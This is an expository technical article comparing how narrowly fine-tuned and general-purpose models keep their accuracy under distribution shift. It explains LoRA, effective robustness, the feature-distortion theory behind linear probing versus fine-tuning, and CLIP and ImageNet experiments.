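# Robustness of narrowly fine-tuned models and general-purpose models when inputs change

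## What is being compared, and how robustness is measured

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general-purpose machine-learning model to a particular job. A hospital might fine-tune a language model on its discharge letters, or a software firm on its support tickets. The adapted model often outperforms the original on new letters or tickets from the same source. Robustness concerns how much of that advantage remains when the inputs change, for example when the letters come from another hospital, a customer describes a fault in unusual words, or someone asks the ticket model to do something unrelated to tickets.

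### From a broad model to a specialist

A neural network turns an input into an output using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, a language model practises predicting an enormous body of raw text, and an image model such as CLIP practises matching web pictures with their captions. Makers of chatbots then add instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good responses) and further training guided by human feedback on answers. Shi, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Specialist or Generalist?*, cite evidence that models gain almost all their capabilities in pretraining, and that about a thousand request–response pairs can be enough to make a competent general assistant. In their own tests, making the same model excel at one task took at least 10,000 examples of that task, even for something as narrow as judging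 whether a text is positive or negative.

A specialist is a model fine-tuned on data for one narrow task or domain, and its base model is the model it started from. A generalist is a broad pretrained model that people use without fine-tuning it for the task. Frontier generalists are the strongest generalists of their time.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, while linear probing trains only the final layer, which converts the network's internal description of an input into scores for the possible answers. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues treat these as the two standard ways to adapt an image classifier in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021).

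LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, falls between them. The network consists largely of big tables of weights, and LoRA freezes each such table and trains a small addition to it. If the frozen table is W₀, with d rows and k columns, then for an input x the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold about 131,000, under one per cent of that. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, settled on rank 16 when they trained three open models to detect phishing emails. The frozen weights can give a false sense of safety. BAx goes into the layer's output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, so a LoRA specialist can behave quite differently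 from its base model. Deleting A and B does bring the base model back exactly.

A model can also be used on a task without any training on it. In zero-shot use, the prompt states the task but contains no worked examples. In-context learning puts worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. For example, in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) gave their models sample passages, each with a question and its answer, before asking the real question.

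### How the inputs change

Data from the same source as the fine-tuning data are in-distribution. A distribution shift is any systematic difference between the fine-tuning data and the data the model later receives. Shifts can come from how data were collected or from later changes in the world. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) give examples of both in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*: a handwriting collection whose makers threw out illegible characters, and models of electricity demand that fail as the climate changes and renewable supply grows.

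The classic case of changed inputs is new data for the same task. For example, Bobe and colleagues fine-tuned spam-filtering models on about 33,700 Enron emails, written in formal office prose in the early 2000s, and also collected phishing messages from around 2020. The task is still to sort bad mail from good, but the writing style and the tricks have changed.

A reworded input states the same facts in different language. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" mean the same thing, so a diagnostic model should give the same answer for either. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) test this. The hard part is making sure that a rewording keeps the meaning, because "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" can score as nearly identical on the usual automatic measures of similarity. The researchers therefore kept a rewording only if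 a separate language model judged that each version logically implied the other. Another model and a clinician then made further checks.

An off-task request asks a specialist model to do something other than the task it learned. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026), written at Dialpad, a company that handles customer calls, describes how this happens in practice. A firm runs one model to label the outcome of a call and another to summarise meetings, with a router that directs each request to one of them. When the router errs, the labelling model receives a transcript with an instruction to summarise it.

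Tamang and colleagues formally distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs X changes but the relation between an input and its correct output, P(Y|X), does not. In semantic shift, P(Y|X) itself changes. Their example is a classifier of cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox, for which neither label is right. Rewording is covariate shift by construction. An off-task request is closer to semantic shift, since the right answer may have a form that the specialist never produced in training. New data for the same task usually count as covariate shift, but not always. If a firm decides that billing complaints are now urgent, the tickets read as before but their correct label changes, and no model could work that out from the ticket alone.

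*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) sorts real chatbot requests by month, type of user and region. In live traffic like this, new users bring new tasks, topics and phrasing at once, so a fall in quality from one month to the next cannot be attributed to any one of them. Seegmiller and Preum expect the problem to be worst for small models with a dedicated user base, such as those for customer service or medical dialogue.

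### Which models to set side by side

A specialist and its base model, tested on the same items, form a matched pair. They have the same size, architecture and pretraining, so any difference in score comes from fine-tuning or from how the test presents the question to each model. Laskar and colleagues tested thirteen open models before and after fine-tuning. On sorting customer messages by intent, the smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, rose from 38.8 to 91.6 per cent exact matches under full fine-tuning. A model of the same family with 8 billion weights rose from 89.7 to 99.5. The specialist's advantage was thus about 53 points in the first pair and 10 in the second, and most of that difference reflects how weak the small base model was.

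Comparisons between matched pairs can also mislead because fine-tuning teaches a model the expected answer format. Bobe and colleagues asked for a single word, "SPAM" or "LEGIT", and counted any output that began with something else as wrong, even if a base model had recognized the phishing attempt and started with an explanation. Some of the fine-tuned model's measured gain may therefore come from following the format, which a better prompt could have achieved without fine-tuning. Alkaeed and colleagues come close to a matched design by comparing general and medical models of the same families and sizes, but a medical model may not have been fine-tuned from the exact general model it is compared with.

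Comparing a specialist with a larger frontier generalist helps a buyer choose between them. Laskar and colleagues also make this comparison, testing a fine-tuned 9-billion-parameter model against closed commercial models used zero-shot. The test items are the same for every model, and with care the prompt is too, but the models differ in size, pretraining data, instruction tuning and often release date. If the frontier model wins, the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning damaged the specialist, because the specialist's own base model might have done even worse. A win for the specialist is not evidence of robustness if the test items resemble its training data.

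The remaining design compares a narrowly fine-tuned model with a broadly fine-tuned one. Ideally, the two differ only in the spread of their training data. Seegmiller and Preum use the same base model, number of training examples and training procedure for each pair of models, and vary only which users' requests went into training. Bobe and colleagues trained their narrow models on only the Enron emails and their broad ones on three collections combined, so the training data differed in volume as well as variety. They also compared the narrow Llama model's score of 0.78 on Enron test emails with the broad Llama model's 0.66 on a mixed test set, and interpreted the difference as a failure to cope with diverse data. But the models were scored on different test sets, and the mixed one may simply be harder.

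Papers use "generalist" in different senses, so their results for generalists are not directly comparable. Bobe and colleagues use it for a detector fine-tuned on phishing emails from three sources, which in the ordinary sense is still a specialist in phishing. *Specialist or Generalist?* uses it for a model with broad instruction tuning and no training on the target task, which is much closer to normal usage. In that paper, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 Yelp examples reached 98.1 per cent accuracy on Yelp reviews, against 91.7 per cent for the same starting model trained on 52,000 assorted instructions.

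### Accuracy under shift, the drop, and effective robustness

Acc_ref(f) is the accuracy of a model f on the reference data, which come from the specialist's own training source, and Acc_shift(f) is its accuracy on the changed data. Wortsman and colleagues prefer "reference" to "in-distribution" because the data are not in-distribution for a zero-shot model, which was never trained on that source.

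Accuracy under shift is Acc_shift(f), and the drop is Acc_ref(f) − Acc_shift(f). These two measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. Many loose claims that specialist models are "brittle" come from quoting only the drop.

Effective robustness comes from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, who ran 204 image classifiers through 213 test conditions. Models that did better on the standard test also did better on the shifted ones, and by a predictable amount. A high score under shift may therefore reflect nothing more than a high score in general. To separate the two, they defined

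ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f))

where β is the trend fitted to ordinary models trained only on the reference data. It gives the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a model with a given reference accuracy. A positive ρ means that the model holds up better than the trend predicts.

The trend is close to a straight line when both accuracies are on a logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The formula is β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where expit is the inverse of logit and w and b come from an ordinary linear regression. The transformation makes sense because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, and going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the errors, while going from 50 to 55 removes only a tenth of them.

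As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort its support emails, then acquires a second company and uses the model on that company's emails too. If w = 1 and b = −ln 3, the trend divides the odds by three. A model that scores 0.90 on the reference data has odds of nine to one, which the trend reduces to three to one, so β gives 0.75.

| Model | Acc_ref | Acc_shift | Drop | β(Acc_ref) | ρ |
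|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Its base model, zero-shot | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Specialist, training cut short | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.57 | +0.08 |

The specialist loses three times as much accuracy as its base model, and its effective robustness is zero, compared with 0.20 for the base model. But it still sorts more of the second company's emails correctly, so it is the better choice for this job. If it had scored 0.66 on the new emails, the choice would depend on how much of the mail came from each company. That would require a break-even calculation, which neither the drop nor ρ can replace.

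In the last row, cutting the training short raised ρ from 0.00 to 0.08 but made the model worse on both sets of emails. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues paired ρ with relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift that a modification brings to a given model, which here is 0.65 − 0.75 = −0.10. A useful modification should score above zero on both. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) likewise warn in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that a model can have high effective robustness and low accuracy on the shifted data.

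The value of ρ depends on β, which in turn depends on the models and data used to fit it. Taori and colleagues found an almost perfect fit (r² of 1.00) for a re-collected version of the standard image test, but r² was only 0.83 for one set of video frames, so small values of ρ there are unreliable. Awadalla and colleagues, working with more than 350 question-answering models, fitted their trend to the fully fine-tuned ones. Full fine-tuning therefore has an effective robustness of about zero by construction, however much performance drops.

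The choice of reference data can even reverse the verdict. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image models trained on ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, with others trained on captioned photos from a collection called YFCC. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models looked more robust; with YFCC as the reference, the ImageNet models did. A model tends to score poorly on a reference set foreign to it, which lowers the bar that β sets for it. The base model's +0.20 in the table owes a good deal to this effect, and Shi, Carlini and colleagues suspect that it inflated the early robustness figures for zero-shot CLIP. Their remedy is to predict accuracy under shift from two reference sets at once, one for each kind of training data:

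β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

In a comparison on small labelled images, the average effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models on one shifted test fell from 3.9 points with one reference set to 0.6 with two. Specialists and generalists nearly always have different training histories, so this is a strong reason to distrust a single-reference ρ when comparing them.

Fitting β also requires dozens of models trained on the same data. Few studies of language-model specialists have them, so most report raw scores and drops. Open-ended text needs a substitute for accuracy. Laskar and colleagues measure word overlap with a reference answer. Seegmiller and Preum have a strong model compare two answers, one from a model trained on older or different users' requests and one from a model trained on requests like those in the test. They report how often the first model loses,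 which is 73 per cent of the time on average. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin, so this does not mean that quality fell by 73 per cent.

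## Theory of why fine-tuning loses accuracy outside its training data

Fine-tuning lowers a model's error on its training examples but can also lower its accuracy on other inputs. The best-known explanation comes from Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They prove, for a network simple enough to analyse exactly, that full fine-tuning can do worse than linear probing on unfamiliar inputs even when both methods fit the training data perfectly.

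### A network with two layers

The network computes

f(x) = vᵀBx

The input x is a list of d numbers. A matrix B with k rows and d columns turns x into k features, the network's internal description of the input. (This B is unrelated to the B in LoRA.) The head v, a list of k numbers, weights the features and adds them up to give the output. B comes from pretraining. The head is new, so it usually starts at zero or at random values.

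Kumar and colleagues have in mind a setting with roughly 10,000 input numbers, 100 features, and training examples that vary in only 5,000 of the 10,000 possible directions. The training data therefore contain no information about the other 5,000 directions.

Let the rows of X be the training inputs and Y the list of correct outputs. The training error is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and gradient descent with very small steps changes the two layers at these rates:

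rate of change of B = 2v(Y − XBᵀv)ᵀX

rate of change of v = 2BXᵀ(Y − XBᵀv)

The bracket Y − XBᵀv contains the network's current errors on the training examples. Suppose u is a direction at right angles to every training input, so that Xu = 0. The first line ends in X, so multiplying it by u gives zero, and Bu never changes. Fine-tuning therefore moves the features of the training inputs but leaves the features of u as they were after pretraining. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven movement feature distortion.

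The network's output for u is vᵀBu. Fine-tuning changes the head v, which all inputs share, so the network applies a head fitted to the altered features of the training data to the unaltered features of u. Linear probing avoids this mismatch by freezing B.

### An example with two inputs

Suppose the true answer is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ could be the severity of two symptoms. The model has one feature, so v is a single number, and pretraining has produced B = (b₁, b₂) = (1, 1). This feature is perfect, since v = 1 gives the right answer for every input. But x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning examples, as it would be if the second symptom never occurred at the hospital that supplied the data.

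Fitting the training data requires only that v·b₁ = 1. Linear probing keeps b₁ at 1, so it learns v = 1 and predicts correctly on all inputs.

During fine-tuning, v changes at a rate equal to some factor times b₁, and b₁ changes at a rate equal to the same factor times v. So v² and b₁² change by the same amount, and v² − b₁² keeps its starting value. (In the general network, vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant.) Combined with v·b₁ = 1, this determines where training ends. If the head starts at v = 0, then v² − b₁² = −1. Substituting b₁ = 1/v gives v⁴ + v² − 1 = 0, so v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. If the head starts at v = 3, the constant is 8, and training ends at v ≈ 2.85 and b₁ ≈ 0.35.

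| Method | Final v | Final b₁ | Output for (1, 0), true value 1 | Output for (0, 1), true value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 3 | 2.85 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.85 |

All three models are perfect on data from the original hospital, so no test on such data could tell them apart.

Stopping the training early doesn't help. To get (0, 1) right, the network needs v = 1. Starting from v = 0, the constant quantity allows v = 1 only when b₁ ≈ 1.41, and the network would then output 1.41 for (1, 0). Starting from v = 3, v² can't fall below 8, so v stays above 2.8. In the general proof, the head must likewise come close to its ideal value for the network to be right in the directions missing from training. If the head started far from that value, the constant quantity forces the features of the training inputs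 to change so much that the network gets those inputs wrong.

### The theorem and its conditions

For the general network, Kumar and colleagues prove that at every moment of fine-tuning

√L_shift ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

L_shift is the mean squared error on the shifted data, and w\* is the list of true coefficients, which is (1, 1) in the example. The other symbols describe the conditions that matter:

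- σ_min(Σ) measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. It is above zero only if they vary in every direction, including those absent from training.
- θ is the largest angle between the directions the pretrained features respond to and the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is zero if some combination of features depends only on directions that training covers.
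- φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal head v\*, with φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|.
- ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones.

The theorem assumes that the rows of B have length one. With the example's features rescaled to meet this assumption, a head that starts at zero, and shifted inputs that vary equally in both directions, the bound is 0.24 and the actual error is 0.38.

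A companion theorem shows that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes vanishingly small relative to that of fine-tuning. On in-distribution data, fine-tuning has lower error whenever the features are imperfect, because it can correct them and linear probing cannot.

The bound is not useful when ε is large, since the right-hand side can then be negative. In that case, the distortion from fine-tuning can cancel the error in the features by luck. If pretraining in the example had produced B = (1, 1.27), the second feature weight would be too big. Linear probing would still end at v = 1 and would output 1.27 for (0, 1). Fine-tuning from zero would still end at v ≈ 0.79 and would output 0.79 × 1.27, which is almost exactly the correct value of 1. Kumar and colleagues think such cancellation is unlikely, but their proof doesn't rule it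 out.

The shift also has to be large. If the new inputs vary only in directions the training data cover, a fine-tuned network that fits the training data is also right on the new inputs, and it beats a probe limited by imperfect features. Real data from a similar source come close to this case. Kumar and colleagues' image experiments include one exception with weaker features and others with mild shifts. With very few training examples, fine-tuning can lose accuracy even on new inputs from the same source, because those inputs can vary in directions the examples don't cover.

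### Probing first, then fine-tuning

Fine-tuning goes wrong because the head starts far from its ideal value, a distance measured by φ, and the features change as the head moves. Linear probing finds a good head with little compute and without changing the features, so one can probe first and then fine-tune the whole network from that head. Kumar and colleagues call this method LP-FT.

In the two-input example, the probe reaches v = 1 and the training errors are zero. Both rates of change are therefore zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the network stays right everywhere. An example with three inputs shows what fine-tuning after the probe can add. The truth is y = x₁ + 0.8x₂ + x₃, the pretrained features are (1, 1, 1), and the training data vary equally in x₁ and x₂ but never in x₃. The probe has one number to fit two different coefficients, so it settles on v = 0.9. This is off by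 0.1 for x₁ and x₂, and also for x₃, whose true coefficient is 1.

Fine-tuning from there moves the first two feature weights to 1.11 and 0.89 and leaves v at 0.90. The network now fits the training data exactly, and its output for (0, 0, 1) is still 0.90. For that input, fine-tuning would have given 0.79 from v = 0 and 2.69 from v = 3. LP-FT thus fits the training distribution as well as fine-tuning does and keeps the probe's small error outside it.

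Kumar and colleagues prove that linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) has no error under shift when the pretrained features are perfect, but probing alone would do just as well in that case. They could not find an upper limit on the error for imperfect features, so the evidence for LP-FT in practice comes from experiments, in which it beat both probing alone and fine-tuning alone on average.

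### From linear networks to language models

In a deep network, fine-tuning also changes the features of unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the features of animal photographs moved during fine-tuning, and found an average distance of 0.0188 for kinds of animal in the training data and 0.0167 for kinds outside it. Features moved farther for the familiar kinds, as predicted, but the difference is small compared with the linear network, where only the features of familiar inputs move.

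Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the argument to transformers, the networks behind language models. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats the output as a linear function of small changes in the weights. After a short run of fine-tuning, the features h(x) of any input x have changed by

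η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

where η is the learning rate and V₀ is the starting head. For each training example xᵢ, δᵢ is the gap between the correct label and the probabilities the model initially predicts. K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a training step on xᵢ moves the features of x. In the linear network, K is proportional to xᵀxᵢ, which is zero for inputs at right angles, and Kumar and colleagues' result about unchanged features drops out as a special case. A transformer has no such guarantee of a zero, so the distortion there is a matter of how much each input's features move.

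The formula also gives two reasons why LP-FT works. First, probing improves the predictions, which makes the δᵢ smaller. Second, probing makes the head's weights larger, so a small change in features produces a large correction of the output, and the features need to move less. The larger head can make the model's probabilities unreliable, which Tomihari and Sato correct with temperature scaling, dividing the scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities.

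Tomihari and Sato, like Kumar and colleagues, analyse classifiers with a new head. A language model that answers "urgent" or "not urgent" usually keeps its pretrained output layer instead, which scores every word in the vocabulary and already works. Neither proof shows what happens in that case, but starting the two-input network with a sensible head gives some idea.

Suppose the features are (1, 1) and the pretrained head is slightly low, at v = 0.9. The base model outputs 0.9 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Fine-tuning on the x₁ axis raises these outputs to 1 and 0.95. Both improve because the same flaw in the head caused both errors. Suppose instead that the head is correct, at v = 1, but the features are (0.8, 1). The base model outputs 0.8 for (1, 0) and a correct 1 for (0, 1). Fine-tuning raises these outputs to 1 and 1.09, which makes the second one wrong. Linear probing causes a larger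 error, because it has to raise v to 1.25 and so outputs 1.25 for (0, 1).

Starting from a pretrained output layer removes the largest part of the problem, which is the arbitrary initial head, but fine-tuning can still reduce accuracy on unfamiliar inputs when the base model's mistakes are specific to the training domain. In that case, the base model used zero-shot is more accurate on those inputs than either the fine-tuned or the probed version. Only a comparison between the fine-tuned model and its own base model would show this, so a probe is the wrong baseline for a language model.

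The choice of prompt and answer words probably matters for the same reason as the starting head. A ticket model that has to reply "urgent" is likely to start with reasonable predictions and small δᵢ, while one that has to reply with an arbitrary code such as "Q7" will start with large δᵢ. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found meaningful prompts critical for the kernel approximation to describe the fine-tuning of language models. That work also bounded the difference between the kernels of LoRA and full fine-tuning, which gives some reason to expect LoRA specialists to distort features too.

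### Distinctions that a specialist loses

Feature distortion concerns new inputs for one task. A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026), a single-author preprint, concerns other tasks. It assumes a set of world states w, the situations a text might be about, each with probability π(w). In state w, after text c, the next word has distribution P_w(·|c). A model merges two states if it responds to them identically throughout a task.

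Dalla Riva first shows that the lowest next-word loss a model can reach is the sum of two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain even if the state were known. The other is an excess, which is zero exactly when the model merges only states that the task never requires it to tell apart. His theorem on specialists and generalists follows from this. If a specialist merges w₁ and w₂, and some other task needs the difference, then its excess loss on that task is at least

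(π(w₁) + π(w₂)) · E_c[ JS( P_w₁(·|c), P_w₂(·|c) ) ]

where E_c is the average over that task's texts. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, here weighted by the probabilities of the two states. It is zero for identical distributions and, when the states are equally likely, one bit for distributions that never overlap.

For example, a telephone company's ticket model sends tickets from customers whose line is still dead and customers whose line came back yesterday to the same technical queue. Merging the two situations doesn't make sorting less accurate, but a summary has to distinguish them. If each situation accounts for a tenth of tickets, and one word in fifty of a summary depends entirely on which situation applies, the bound is 0.2 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.004 bits per word. The loss is certain but tiny on average, although that one word may be the most important in the summary.

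The other half of the theorem concerns the generalist. If the generalist has zero excess loss on an equal mixture of all the tasks, it has zero excess on each of them. It therefore matches every specialist on the specialist's own task and beats any specialist that has merged states that must be kept distinct for another task. This assumption is strong because it already rules out any gain from specialising. Real generalists are well short of it, as the large gains from fine-tuning small models on customer intents show. If the generalist has also merged states that matter, the theorem doesn't determine which model does better. Dalla Riva shows separately that a class of models too limited to keep all the necessary distinctions must have some excess, so a small specialist could beat a small generalist on the specialist's own task.

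The theorem also assumes that the merging happens. Dalla Riva argues separately that it might happen if training penalises complexity, because a model then does better by dropping any distinction that improves prediction by less than the penalty for keeping it. He says this penalty is a model of simplicity pressure, and that ordinary training may not have it. A specialist also inherits its base model's distinctions, and it isn't obvious why training on a narrow task would erase the ones it doesn't use. In the two-input example, fine-tuning from zero ends with B = (1.27, 1), so the network still responds to x₂, but at the wrong scale. Dalla Riva leaves the case of a shared base with small task-specific changes, which includes LoRA, for further analysis. His experiments train tiny transformers on texts such as translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and none compares a fine-tuned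 specialist with its base model.

For language models, the more serious limitation is that the theorem requires exact merging and assumes ideal use of the remaining distinctions. Suppose the ticket model answers every request with a queue label, but gives that label slightly different probabilities for the dead line and the repaired one. It has merged nothing, so the bound does not apply, yet it still answers a request for a summary with a useless label. Dalla Riva calls this shortfall a decoding gap and does not bound its size for real models. The labelling model that receives a request for a meeting summary could easily be failing this way.

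What a user can do depends on which of the two failures has occurred. Dalla Riva proves that if a model's outputs are the same for two states under every possible prompt, in-context learning cannot separate them, and only further training can. If the model still represents the distinction, a better prompt or room to write out intermediate steps may recover it.

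## Experiments on image classifiers before and after fine-tuning

CLIP can classify images before any fine-tuning, which makes the effect of fine-tuning easy to measure. Zero-shot CLIP labels a photo by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picking the closest match. OpenAI, which built CLIP, published a first comparison of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models in 2021. In those figures, which Wortsman and colleagues reproduce, training a final layer on ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2 to 85.4 per cent, but lowered average accuracy over five shifted test sets from 73.3 to 71.8 per cent.

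### CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the comparison with the CLIP model ViT-L/14@336px and added full fine-tuning. These are the percentages of images each version classified correctly:

| Test set | Contents | Zero-shot | Final layer only | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photos from the fine-tuning source, 1,000 classes | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
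| ImageNetV2 | New photos, collected by the same procedure | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions, 200 classes | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches instead of photos | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied scenes, 113 classes shared with ImageNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Photos that an older network, ResNet-50, got wrong, 200 classes | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
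| Average of the five shifted sets | | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the test sets have different numbers of classes. Zero-shot CLIP does better on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet-R has fewer classes.

Full fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and 6.3 on ImageNetV2, the shifted test set most similar to ImageNet. It lost 3.0 points on ImageNet Sketch, 5.8 on ObjectNet, 9.2 on ImageNet-R and 12.3 on ImageNet-A. The zero-shot score on ObjectNet is, if anything, too low, since using ObjectNet's own class names instead of ImageNet's raises it by 2.3 points. The ImageNet-A result may overstate the harm from fine-tuning, because the set consists of images that one conventional classifier got wrong, and a model fine-tuned on ImageNet may share more of those mistakes than a model trained on web captions does.

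Whether the fine-tuned model is better overall depends on the photos it will receive. Suppose a share p of them resemble ImageNet and the rest come equally from the five shifted sets. The fine-tuned model is then better if 9.6p is greater than 4.8(1 − p), which means that p must be above a third. Without ImageNetV2, the average loss on the shifted sets is 7.6 points, and p must be above 44 per cent.

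These results also limit how much feature distortion can explain. Wortsman and colleagues began fine-tuning from CLIP's own caption-based classifier, not the arbitrary starting head in Kumar and colleagues' theorem, and accuracy under shift still fell. Training only the final layer, with the features frozen, lowered accuracy on the same four sets by 1.6 to 3.7 points, so a head that suits ImageNet photos can evidently be worse for drawings. But most of the loss appeared only when training could also change the features. The five-set average fell by 0.8 points with final-layer training and by 4.8 with full fine-tuning.

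### Why validation data hide the damage

Developers usually choose training settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), by checking accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from the fine-tuning source. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, for ten epochs (passes through the training data) at learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶. The two models differed by as much as 8 points under shift but by only 0.3 points on ImageNet, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet would have had almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

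Choosing a learning rate by validation accuracy can also produce a less robust model. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ improved accuracy on ImageNet by 5 points but reduced accuracy under distribution shift by 8. As in the two-symptom example, validation data from the training source contain few or none of the inputs on which accuracy falls.

### Robustness in the course of training

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning, whereas most studies measure it only at the end. Their main models were Big Transfer networks, the largest of which was pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. During fine-tuning on ImageNet, effective robustness rose to a peak and then declined. Networks trained from random weights never had significant effective robustness. By the end of training, effective robustness had disappeared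 on ImageNetV2, but the same model still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

A model can lose effective robustness while its accuracy under shift is still rising, and this is what they observed in the later stages of fine-tuning. The CLIP figures for ImageNetV2 make the point concrete. The trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to ordinary ImageNet models is

logit(Acc_shift) = 0.9225 · logit(Acc_ref) − 0.4896

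Zero-shot CLIP scored 76.6 per cent on ImageNet, for which the formula predicts 64.7 on ImageNetV2. It scored 70.5, so its effective robustness was 5.8 points. The fully fine-tuned model scored 76.8 on ImageNetV2, and the formula predicts 76.9. Fine-tuning thus removed all the effective robustness, but the fine-tuned model was still 6.3 points more accurate on ImageNetV2 than zero-shot CLIP. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning reduced accuracy itself. The claim that fine-tuning "destroys robustness" could refer to either result, but only the loss of accuracy is a reason to keep the base model.

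Accuracy under shift can also start to fall late in training. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, found this in networks that reconstruct a medical scan from a quarter of the usual measurements, which makes scanning faster. A network trained on brain scans improved on both brains and knees for about 15 epochs, but from then until epoch 60 it improved only slightly on brains and got worse on knees. Lin and Heckel call this distributional overfitting and recommend stopping early. In their largest experiment, they stopped training when gains on familiar scans became marginal, a rule that requires no shifted data.

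Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to preserve effective robustness until the end of fine-tuning, and none worked. One possible cause of the loss was that the network forgets its pretraining data. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 69 to 39 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Mixing ImageNet examples into the fine-tuning kept ImageNet accuracy at 63 per cent but didn't preserve any more effective robustness. Keeping the pretrained output layer made no significant difference either. Training on the hardest examples raised effective robustness but lowered final accuracy. Forgetting seems to be at most part of the cause of the loss, though these tests used CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of the CIFAR-10 test set, and larger shifts might give a different answer.

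### Full fine-tuning against linear probing on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested their theory on ten shifts. For ImageNet they used CLIP ViT-B/16, and for the other datasets ResNet-50 networks with various kinds of pretraining. They chose training settings using validation data from the fine-tuning source. Accuracy on the shifted data was as follows:

| Fine-tuning data | Shifted test data | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning |
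|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL, another photo collection with shared classes | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Entity-30, photos in 30 broad classes such as "fruit" | Other subtypes of the same classes | 63.2 | 60.7 |
| Living-17, animals (for "bear", black and sloth bears) | Other subtypes (brown and polar bears) | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| FMoW, satellite images of North America | Satellite images of Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 |
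| DomainNet sketches | Photos, clip art and paintings of the same things | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 70.6 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 45.7 | 27.8 |

On new data from the fine-tuning sources, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 for linear probing. On the shifted data, it averaged 59.3 per cent, compared with 66.2 for probing. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on only two of the shifted datasets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to replicate the original test sets.

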